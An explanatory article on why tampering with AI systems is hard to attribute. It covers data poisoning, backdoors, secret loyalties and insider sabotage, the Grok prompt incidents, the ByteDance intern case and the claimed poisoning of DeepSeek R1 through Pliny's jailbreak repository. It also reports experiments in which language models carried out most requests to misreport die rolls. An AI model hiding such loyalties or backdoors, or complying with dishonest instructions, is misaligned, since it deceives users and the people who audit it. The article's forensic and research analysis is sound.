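# Plausible deniability in AI-mediated wrongdoing: why it is hard to show who tampered with a model

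## What must be shown to say who tampered with a model?

Tampering with an AI system means making a secret or unauthorised change to its model, training data, code or instructions. People who do this can often deny it afterwards, because AI systems also go wrong by accident, and an accident can look just like sabotage to an outsider. In computer security, *repudiation* means denying an action when nobody can prove that it took place. *Plausible deniability* is broader. Someone has it when the available evidence fits an innocent explanation well enough that nobody can prove they were responsible. An engineer who says she never touched a file is repudiating the change. If she admits the change and says she was correcting an error, she is no longer repudiating it, but she may still have plausible deniability.

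A hypothetical lender uses a model to screen loan applications. In March, it updates the model. Before the update, the model rejected about 30% of applicants in every district. Afterwards, it rejects 45% in one district and 32% elsewhere, and nobody at the lender has announced a change of policy.

### How a model is made, and who can change it

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, numbers that a training algorithm sets by working through examples. The lender's examples are past loans, each with facts about the borrower and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The algorithm repeatedly takes a batch of loans, compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how to govern machine learning, divides a model's life into collecting data, cleaning it, training, testing on examples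 held back from training, serving and retirement. Many organisations avoid the expense of training a model from scratch by *fine-tuning* one that another company has trained, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. If it is a language model, they also write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message.

The model is only one part of the *decision pipeline*, which is everything between an input and a decision. The lender's model produces a score, but data feeds supply the applicant's income and local property values, a rule compares the score with a threshold, and a loan officer signs off on the result. Chat products are similar. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who think they are talking directly to a model are using a larger system that checks inputs and processes outputs. A decision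 can therefore change without any change to the model's weights.

Different people can change different parts of a lender's system. An outside vendor can alter a dataset before the lender buys it, and the clerks who label old loans can change the labels. Engineers control the training code and, through it, the weights. Operations staff choose which model file to deploy and set the decision threshold. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they can control, which may be the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, its source code (including the random number generator and borrowed software libraries) or the inputs it receives in use. At a small lender, one employee may control most of these.

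### What tampering can look like

*Data poisoning* means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in an application. NIST notes that the usual way of planting a backdoor requires control of both the training data and later inputs, because someone has to present the trigger.

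*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a *secret loyalty* as a model's disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. It gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible beneficiaries. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. An investigator who observes a model favouring someone has therefore not yet shown that anyone intentionally caused it, because the favouritism may result from what the training data happened to contain.

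Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, fit these forms into a threat model for the most advanced general-purpose systems. They define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, and they divide attacks on it by aim into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, and performance tests tend to catch it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. It ranges from a broad political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions, to backdoors that stay inactive during testing, to loyalties so sophisticated that the model schemes on the attacker's behalf. They judged that models could not yet scheme in this way but might soon be able to.

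The attacker's route affects how many suspects there are. Evidence that the poison came from the open web rules out almost nobody, because anyone can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it for *pre-training*, the first and largest round of training. The attacker cannot control whether that text survives filtering. Datasets for later rounds, such as fine-tuning, are mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes inside access, and an insider can study the filters first. Evidence that the poison entered during fine-tuning therefore points towards staff, contractors or someone using their credentials. An intruder might also train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the real one.

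Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of actor that might tamper with a model: nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools) whose goals have diverged from their developers'. They rate states the most likely, and observe that the risk of attribution and its diplomatic consequences hold states back. Deniability weakens that restraint. Insiders start with legitimate access and know where monitoring is thin. Executives can override security controls and influence the internal review of their own conduct, while junior engineers handle data and weights directly and attract less notice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) records that leading developers concede they cannot currently defend against sophisticated insiders.

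Banerjee and Aarne leave attackers who want money off the list, arguing that stealing weights or using ransomware pays better. That reasoning does not apply to the lender, because someone could profit directly from tampering with a loan model. A rival might want the district's business, or a broker might want its applicants desperate.

### Why nobody can simply read the model

Suppose the lender used ordinary software, and someone had added a line of code that made it reject applicants from the district. An auditor could read that line, then check the version-control system, which records which account added each line and when. A programmer can disguise malice as a bug or work from a stolen account, but the auditor still has a specific line and a named account to investigate.

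A trained model has no such line. Whatever makes the model reject the district is spread across its weights, all of which were set by the training algorithm in a run that an authorised engineer started as part of normal work. Banerjee and Aarne write that an attacker who poisons the data can bias the outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished system. Cruder changes are easier to catch. Weights that someone has set to zero are visible, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the copies saved during training. Checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, can expose a swapped model if somebody computed one for the genuine file.

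Intent is even harder to infer from a model. Developers commonly try many training configurations and keep whichever works best, often without knowing why it works. Staeves and colleagues therefore conclude that investigators can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged incidentally. They advise starting with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and examining the model itself only as a last resort. The useful evidence is *provenance*, the documented origin and history of a dataset, model or piece of code, and the *audit trail*, a time-ordered record of who did what to the system. If an organisation kept neither, investigators have only the model's weights to examine.

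### Five explanations for the same rejections

At least five stories fit the lender's figures, and four of them could involve tampering. Each of those four also has an innocent twin.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would separate it | Innocent twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered labels | Someone marked repaid loans from the district as defaults | Labels disagree with the repayment ledger; retraining on the ledger's labels removes the extra rejections | A faulty merge of two tables mislabelled the loans |
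| Changed threshold | Someone raised the pass mark | The same applicants get the same scores and different decisions | A manager tightened lending and never checked the effect by district |
| Edited data feed | Someone lowered the incomes that the feed supplies for the district | Saved inputs disagree with applicants' documents; rerunning with the true figures restores the approvals | The supplier changed its units |
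| Poisoned outside dataset | Someone planted invented defaulters in data that the lender bought | Entries match no real borrowers; retraining without the dataset removes the extra rejections | The vendor collected a bad sample |
| Honest shift in the data | A large employer closed and more borrowers defaulted | Bank records confirm the defaults; retraining on verified data leaves the rejections in place | (This is the innocent case) |

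The threshold case shows how small a change an attacker may need to make. Suppose the pass mark rises from 600 to 620 for everyone. If 15% of the district's applicants score between the two marks, and only 2% of applicants elsewhere do, rejections rise from 30% to 45% in the district and from 30% to 32% elsewhere. The change does not name the district. A manager who typed the new number without knowing those percentages made a blunder, but one who typed the same number after looking them up may have done something much worse.

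Real updates also combine several changes. The investigator has to separate them by replacing one component at a time, for example by testing the old model with the new threshold and then the new model with the old data feed. That requires old copies of each component. It also requires repeated retraining, because two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models even without tampering, which might account for a gap of a point or two. A gap of fifteen points would be hard to attribute to chance. But labels can be falsified in the same month that defaults really rise, and then the rise in defaults explains only part of the gap.

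Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a similar invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and the possible causes include poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document store, instructions hidden in the assistant's inputs and a model update. They want investigators to also consider the null hypothesis that a faithfully working model produced the harmful output without any attack. They also warn that the same input may produce different outputs, which can itself provide plausible deniability.

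In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scenario, each party's conclusions depend on the evidence it can access. The company that built the model has the weights and training data, and traces the steering to poisoned examples with high confidence. The financial firm has only its logs and the document store. It shows that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reaches medium confidence. The regulator sees only outputs, learns that the builder has since updated the model, and reports with low confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their method across real investigations. Still, even in their own illustration, the company with the most access identifies the poisoned data but not who poisoned it.

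### Four things to establish

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define attribution as the process of identifying who is responsible for a model's failure, and keep it apart from accountability, which is the responsibility itself. Much of what they survey under that heading detects outliers, drifting data or poisoned examples, which they treat as a precondition for attribution. Getting from there to a person takes several separate findings:

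1. that someone or something made a change;
2. that the change caused the harm;
3. which account or automated process made it;
4. which person was behind it, and with what intent.

Any one of these can be impossible to prove even when the rest can be proven. An analyst might write to a friend that she has "fixed" the district, and the log might record her account opening the label file that night, just before the rejections rose. But if the lender overwrote the old file, nobody can show that she altered anything. Or the lender might have both versions and find 400 changed labels, but be unable to show that the changes did harm, because the district's economy had collapsed and retraining on the correct labels leaves the rejections at 45%.

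In another version, the changed labels do account for the rejections and a colleague heard the analyst boast of it, but the log shows only that the change came from an account shared by six people and a nightly script, so no technical record supports the boast. Finally, the log may show that the change came from her own account, and she may agree that she made it but say that she was following a spreadsheet of corrections from another team. The technical questions are then answered, and the case depends on what she believed when she made the change.

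The question of which person did it can also have more than one answer. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine from which an attack came, the individual at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. The analyst, for example, may have acted on a manager's orders. What an inquiry needs to establish depends on its purpose, as the same paper says of cyber incidents generally. The lender needs only the first two findings to repair the model, while its security team needs to identify the account to close it, and a prosecutor needs to identify the person.

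Investigators have the weakest tools for the second finding. Staeves and colleagues rated questions an investigator might ask by whether working techniques exist to answer them. Established methods can show whether someone replaced a model during deployment. Methods must be adapted to find alterations in a large training set, because people cannot read that much data and automatic anomaly detection is too unreliable. They found no adequate forensic technique for working out what a given change to the data or training settings did to the model. The ratings rest on their judgement, and they tried their framework on only one case. Still, the lender has the same problem. If it cannot afford to retrain the model, it may have to argue causation from timing.

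### How much proof is enough

An internal inquiry can act on fairly little evidence. Under English employment law, for example, the test is whether the employer genuinely believed the employee had committed the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. A civil court usually decides whether the claim is more likely true than not, although some American courts require clear and convincing evidence of fraud. Criminal prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most serious offences, the defendant's state of mind.

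Having to prove four findings makes these thresholds harder to meet than they look. If the lender is 80% confident of each, and the four are independent, its confidence that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Civil courts generally test the elements of a claim one at a time, so the lender might win even though its full account is probably false. Legal scholars have argued over this puzzle for decades. In practice the findings are seldom independent, since several can rest on the same log and fail together if it is missing.

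Whether the analyst with the spreadsheet can plausibly deny tampering depends on who is judging her account. Her employer may reasonably disbelieve her and fire her. A civil judge would weigh her account against the evidence of motive and could rule for either side. In a criminal trial, if the spreadsheet exists and contains even some of the 400 corrections, the possibility of an honest mistake creates reasonable doubt. Even complete proof that an insider tampered with a model might not be enough legally, because Banerjee and Aarne knew of no test of whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, covers an employee who subverts a model through access she was entitled to use.

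## What happened when companies had to explain an altered AI system?

The lender's investigators could open its files, but in real cases the public mostly has to rely on what the company chooses to disclose. Three cases from 2024 and 2025 left enough of a record to go through step by step. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain several episodes in which its chatbot Grok behaved strangely. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with model training. Two security researchers claimed that text in a public code repository had changed the behaviour of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

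### Grok's instructions in February and May 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within days, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI let anyone read the prompt. Euronews (2025) described an archived conversation in which Grok revealed the instruction when a user asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, Musk's social network. Grok called Musk "a notable contender" anyway.

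Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, replied on X that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He wrote that xAI had reverted it as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point", according to the posts quoted by Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*. In another post, dated 23 February and reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Babuschkin added, without naming the employee, that the person had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture.

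The first two steps of attribution are fairly well established here. Users saw the instruction, xAI admitted to it, and it describes the answers it was supposed to suppress. Euronews also confirmed that the line was gone, and Grok then named Musk without hedging. For the remaining steps, outsiders have only Babuschkin's word, because xAI disclosed no record of whose account made the edit, whether anyone had asked for it, or who else knew. Babuschkin wrote that he wished the employee had asked first, which suggests that one person could change a live product's instructions without approval.

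Questions about Grok's behavior continued after the prompt was restored. Tests in April found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using less visible controls, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but Grok also draws on fresh search results, which could have changed its answers without any action by xAI. When someone asked for more transparency about such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

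On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Musk had repeatedly amplified this far-right conspiracy theory. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about the killing of white farmers. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour first, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently.

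xAI responded the next day. It blamed an "unauthorized modification", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The fuller text in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* puts the change at about 3:15 in the morning. Someone had altered the bot's prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic, xAI wrote, and had circumvented the company's review process to do so. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

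xAI again named nobody. It did not explain how an unauthorised person could have reached the prompt unnoticed, as Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. The phrase "rogue employee", which spread widely in the press, came from Grok itself, according to WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*. Grok had posted it in reply to xAI's statement. That makes it worthless as evidence, because a chatbot composing a reply on X has no particular knowledge of who edited its prompt.

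The word "unauthorized" implies some findings about the third and fourth steps. xAI must have known something about the route the change took to know that it bypassed review. It would also normally have to identify the person and check with their managers to know that nobody had approved the change. Perhaps xAI did all of this and kept the name private, as many employers would, or it may have found an edit with no matching approval and stopped there. Outsiders cannot tell which. They also lost some of the material they could have studied, because X appeared to have systematically deleted Grok's replies, according to The Decoder. A platform has an obvious reason to remove that kind of material, but a company hiding evidence would also delete it.

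It is also unclear how much harm the altered prompt did. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which had reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. Four days later, xAI had still not said whether the answer and the prompt were connected.

### Grok in July 2025

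xAI gave its most detailed explanation after a worse failure. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok four days earlier.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account at length, and a Dutch site, *Groks instructies*, reproduces it in full. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July to code that runs before the bot's model accidentally added a set of old, abandoned instructions to the prompt. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. Its engineers then ran *ablations*, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which part produced the effect. They blamed three instructions: not to fear offending people who are politically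 correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that the combination had led Grok to echo whatever extremism was already in a thread. The engineers deleted the instructions and replayed the posts that had set Grok off to confirm that the problem was gone.

The lender would need roughly this kind of test to distinguish a changed threshold from changed data. xAI described no comparable test in the other prompt incidents, and for this one it reported only the conclusions. It did not say how often Grok produced extremist replies with each line present and absent, so nobody outside the company could judge how much of the behaviour the three lines explained.

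xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after the May incident so that the public could check its changes, but the files held only part of what Grok could receive. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who writes about language models, initially suspected two published lines, one of which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (*14 posts tagged "grok"*). xAI then blamed different text, including a line about offending people who are politically correct. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Other parts of the abandoned instructions that xAI listed in July had been public. In May, Newsday had seen on GitHub the sentences telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. Willison blamed the gap on xAI's habit of updating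 the files by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically.

Willison also quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the outburst on a prompt, because other companies' models do not turn to Nazism after a small change of wording. xAI had written that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But Musk posted on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The two accounts are compatible if the old instructions brought out something that training had already put there, but then xAI's explanation covers only the trigger. In its statement, xAI also did not explain who wrote the update or why it could still draw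 on abandoned instructions.

xAI had meanwhile released Grok 4, on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*.

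Willison (2025) paid for a Grok account and, on his first attempt, got it to search for Musk's views before answering. The search appeared in the log of reasoning steps that Grok shows to users. But another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides. He then had Grok print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behaviour. Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so a request for its opinion may have led it to look for his.

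On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This time anyone could read the edit on GitHub.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model, evidently Grok 4, that systematically consulted one individual's views. "Systematically" seems a little strong given how much the results varied, but the searches certainly happened. There is no evidence of a change that caused the searches, so attribution fails at the first step. Willison's guess is reasonable, but users would have seen the same searches and the same clean prompt if someone at xAI had deliberately trained Grok to defer to Musk. The more recent *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems downplay controversies about the companies that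 created them, and that pattern is hard to attribute for the same reason.

Outsiders can also suspect concealment before they have the evidence to confirm it. In the same week, an anonymous customer reported that Grok 4 Heavy, which came with a $300-a-month plan, refused to reveal its system prompt. This looked like a retreat from the openness that Babuschkin had praised in February. Willison then added that a display fault on the website might be the cause, and that nobody outside the company could be sure. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website later exposed the instructions for several of its personas, including one meant to convince users of conspiracy theories.

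### ByteDance and its intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media said a trainee had planted malicious code in ByteDance's training system. According to Fortune (2024), the posts put the damage at up to $10 million, and some claimed that the trainee had attended meetings about the disruption while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training task (quoted in Chen, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*). It denied that the losses ran to millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors (Digital Watch, *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*).

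The following month, news emerged that ByteDance had sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that Tian, a doctoral student, had tampered with the code of an internal research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance said that its official projects and other business were unaffected. Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

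ByteDance's account covers all four steps, including a motive, but it is one side of a lawsuit. The public knows the case through the company's statements and press summaries of its claim, which give ByteDance's version in far more detail than Tian's. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) noted that ByteDance declined to comment on the suit when Reuters asked. The court agreed to hear the case, but no judgment appears to have become public.

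It is easy to give an innocent explanation in general terms. Researchers share code and processors, training runs fail for many reasons, and one person's careless edit can wreck a colleague's experiment. To rule out such an explanation, ByteDance would need the altered code, evidence that the edits made runs fail, login records tying the edits to Tian rather than to someone using his account, and evidence that he meant harm. ByteDance may have all of this, since it would have had little reason to sue if it expected to lose.

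A lawsuit at least puts the allegations before a judge and lets the defendant answer them, which xAI's posts did not do. ByteDance said the incident affected no official project, so it would also have to show how tampering with one research project cost 8 million yuan, presumably in wasted computing and staff time.

In December 2024, a paper with Tian as the first of its five authors won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper came from ByteDance's commercial products and technology department and Peking University, according to Yicai's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award*. The award suggests that this kind of insider would be hard to screen for, because ByteDance was accusing someone who had helped produce some of its best research. It has no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

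### The text that may have reached DeepSeek's R1

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a researcher who publishes *jailbreaks*, prompts that get language models to ignore their safeguards. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator reported in *Poison in the Pipeline* (February 2025) that DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its safeguards when a user's request mentioned Pliny by name. They wrote that R1 had no live internet connection at the time, so it must have learned the behaviour in training. They inferred that DeepSeek had collected Pliny's public repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models and trained R1 on it. They also recalled a July 2024 online discussion where a participant predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect new models.

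This was a successful attack only if the repository was in R1's training data and caused the behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny infer both from what R1 did. As confirmation, they cite a post on X in which Figueroa himself called the incident data poisoning. They offer no statement from DeepSeek and no test of how R1 responded to similar requests that didn't mention Pliny.

The claim has since gained authority through repetition. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with it as proof that attacks on the integrity of AI systems already happen "in the wild", and they write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1. Their only source for the claim is the article Pliny co-wrote.

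Other explanations fit the same behaviour. R1's safeguards were weak to begin with. *Illusory Safety*, a February 2025 study listed by the research organisation FAR.AI, called them "illusory and easily removed", so a successful jailbreak is little evidence of planted text. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from ordinary online discussion of his work and followed a request to imitate it. In that case, text about Pliny would have influenced R1's behaviour without anyone having planted it.

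A third possibility is that the model fetched the text while answering. Pliny made a similar demonstration with Qwen 2.5, another Chinese model, and some observers called that data poisoning too. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, disagreed. He told The Stack (*AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*) that a key phrase had led the model's search tool to Pliny's repository, and that the model had followed what it found there. If Figueroa and Pliny are right that R1 had no internet connection, it could not have fetched the text this way.

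Anyone could have checked, because DeepSeek released R1's weights for download. A tester could run the model on a disconnected computer, so that it couldn't search the web, and compare its response to Pliny's name with its response to an invented one. A large difference would show that R1 had learned something specific about Pliny, but not that the repository was the source. Only DeepSeek's training records could establish that directly. Even then, intent would be unclear, because people publish jailbreaks for others to use, and a developer who scrapes them by accident has not necessarily been attacked.

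### Who held the evidence

| Episode | Was there a change? | Did it cause the harm? | Which account or process? | Which person, and with what intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Yes; users read the instruction and xAI confirmed it | Probably; the instruction matches the missing answers | Undisclosed | An unnamed employee trying to help, according to xAI |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, according to xAI | Probably; xAI said so, and the timing and topic fit | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
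| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Yes, according to xAI | In part at least; xAI described tests but gave no figures | A code update, according to xAI | Nobody named; an accident, according to xAI |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | None shown | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Alleged by ByteDance | Alleged by ByteDance | Alleged by ByteDance | Tian, out of resentment, as ByteDance alleges; no public judgment |
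| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | The text was public; its use in training is unproven | Unproven | Pliny's own repository | Pliny, who co-wrote the claim; intent unclear |

xAI and ByteDance each investigated themselves, and each decided how far its public account would go. xAI's explanations end with an unnamed employee or a faulty update, either of which keeps its management out of the story. ByteDance's leads to a named individual, which supports a claim for damages, and it reassures customers that the products they use were untouched. Neither account is false merely because it suits the company. But a reader cannot distinguish a company that lost the trail from one that followed it somewhere embarrassing.

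The incentives are reversed in the DeepSeek case. Pliny is known for breaking models, so he had good reason to take credit, and the only point nobody disputes is that he wrote the text. His confession leaves the first two steps unproven, even though investigators tend to treat a confession as the end of a case. DeepSeek could prove or disprove those steps, but it had no obvious reason to announce that its training data contained jailbreaks.

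Public evidence was most useful in February and on 15 July 2025, when outsiders could read the instruction itself instead of a description of it. The antisemitic posts in July showed that a prompt on GitHub helps an investigator only if it is the one the model received, because the decisive lines were somewhere else.

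## Does acting through an AI system help people escape blame?

People can also gain deniability without making any secret change. Suppose the lender's credit manager wants fewer loans in the troubled district but knows she could not defend an order to reject its applicants. She could instead tell her data team to cut defaults by a fifth and let the training algorithm determine which applicants to reject. If the new model rejects the district's applicants, all the files will be genuine and all the updates approved. Investigators could trace the rejections to her instruction but still be unable to prove her intent, because lenders routinely give that instruction.

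### Telling a machine to cheat without saying so

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when they can be this vague. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which earned 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

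Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| Who reported, and on what instructions | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant reported in person | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| A program followed the participant's rule for each face of the die | Every rule repeated the roll | About 75% |
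| A program learned from one of three example datasets that the participant picked | The examples contained only accurate reports | About 50% |
| A program followed a seven-notch dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | The dial stood at "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same.

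To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to write out the lie, with something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, the participant only chose a setting. The program then picked rolls at random and altered them until all the rolls added up to the total for that setting, so the participant never chose a false number and could not have known which reports would be false.

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation for the drop in honesty. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that examples and goals would lower honesty because they offer more plausible deniability, but honesty also fell by about 20 points when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. The dial also had six dishonest settings and only one honest one, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers expected the vaguer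 methods to attract more users, but about half the participants delegated regardless of which method they were offered.

The participants' excuse was rather weak. Nobody could earn more than 35 cents without misreporting, so "maximize profit" could hardly mean anything else. The credit manager's instruction has many innocent interpretations, since a data team can also cut defaults by checking incomes more carefully. An ordinary business goal may therefore be a better excuse than the dial was. To rule out the innocent interpretations, investigators would need evidence beyond the instruction itself, such as an email showing that she knew which applicants the model would drop.

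Vagueness had a smaller effect with language models, which take instructions in ordinary words. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, they described about a quarter of those instructions as asking for cheating. Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people.

The bigger difference was that AI agents obeyed requests to cheat more often than human agents did. Three of the four language models in the experiment carried out 98% of the requests for maximum cheating, and the fourth carried out 79%. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, the models complied in about 60% of cases. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two experiments, even though refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction reduced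 the models' compliance the most. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

A subordinate who refuses a dishonest order can also testify about it. Giving the order to a machine avoids creating that witness but may leave a written prompt. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. That depends on whether anyone keeps the prompts.

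### Whether observers punish delegators less

An excuse is useful only if other people accept it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten pattern puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a stranger's bonus. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The stranger could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

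Strangers in the machine group gave an average of €0.85 when a chooser's own answer had failed and €1.30 when the chooser had delegated to a machine that failed. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. In the human group, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This only weakly supports the idea that machines make better scapegoats than people. Feier and colleagues compared delegating with not delegating within each group, but they did not report testing whether the difference between the 44-cent gap in one group and the 10-cent gap in the other was statistically significant. In addition, the failures were honest mistakes on a puzzle, so the experiment did not show how people judge someone who used a machine to do wrong.

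Two later experiments on deliberate selfishness or dishonesty found no special leniency for people who used AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 Americans judged people who could keep a whole sum or give 40% of it to a charity. Some of those being judged had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. The judges could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment, and each point cost the decision-maker three. They spent an average of 5.41 points on selfish people who had received no advice, 4.35 on those whom another person had advised to be selfish, and 4.33 on those given the same advice by GPT-4.

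Selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, and whether it came from an AI or a person made no difference. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a one-point difference. The judges considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice rather than a person's, but did not punish them more.

Leib and colleagues gave people advice they had not asked for. Outside the laboratory, someone can keep rewording a question until a chatbot recommends what they already wanted to do. A manager would find it harder to try one human adviser after another, because the advisers might talk to each other.

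In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), 600 people told either a person or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls. False reports could cost a charity money. People made more unethical requests of the AI agents. A separate group of 300 observers could pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the instructor's gain and gave it to the charity. They flagged the worst instructions most often, and were as likely to flag a given instruction to an AI agent as to a person. In the experiment, the extra flagging of instructions to AI agents fully offset the extra harm from delegating to them.

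The observers could do this because they saw the instruction. The lender's staff may see only the rejections, and even those who see the manager's target have no obvious reason to report it. The result suggests that acting through a machine does little to protect someone from blame when others can see the instruction, but it doesn't show how much protection a machine gives when the instruction is missing or ambiguous.

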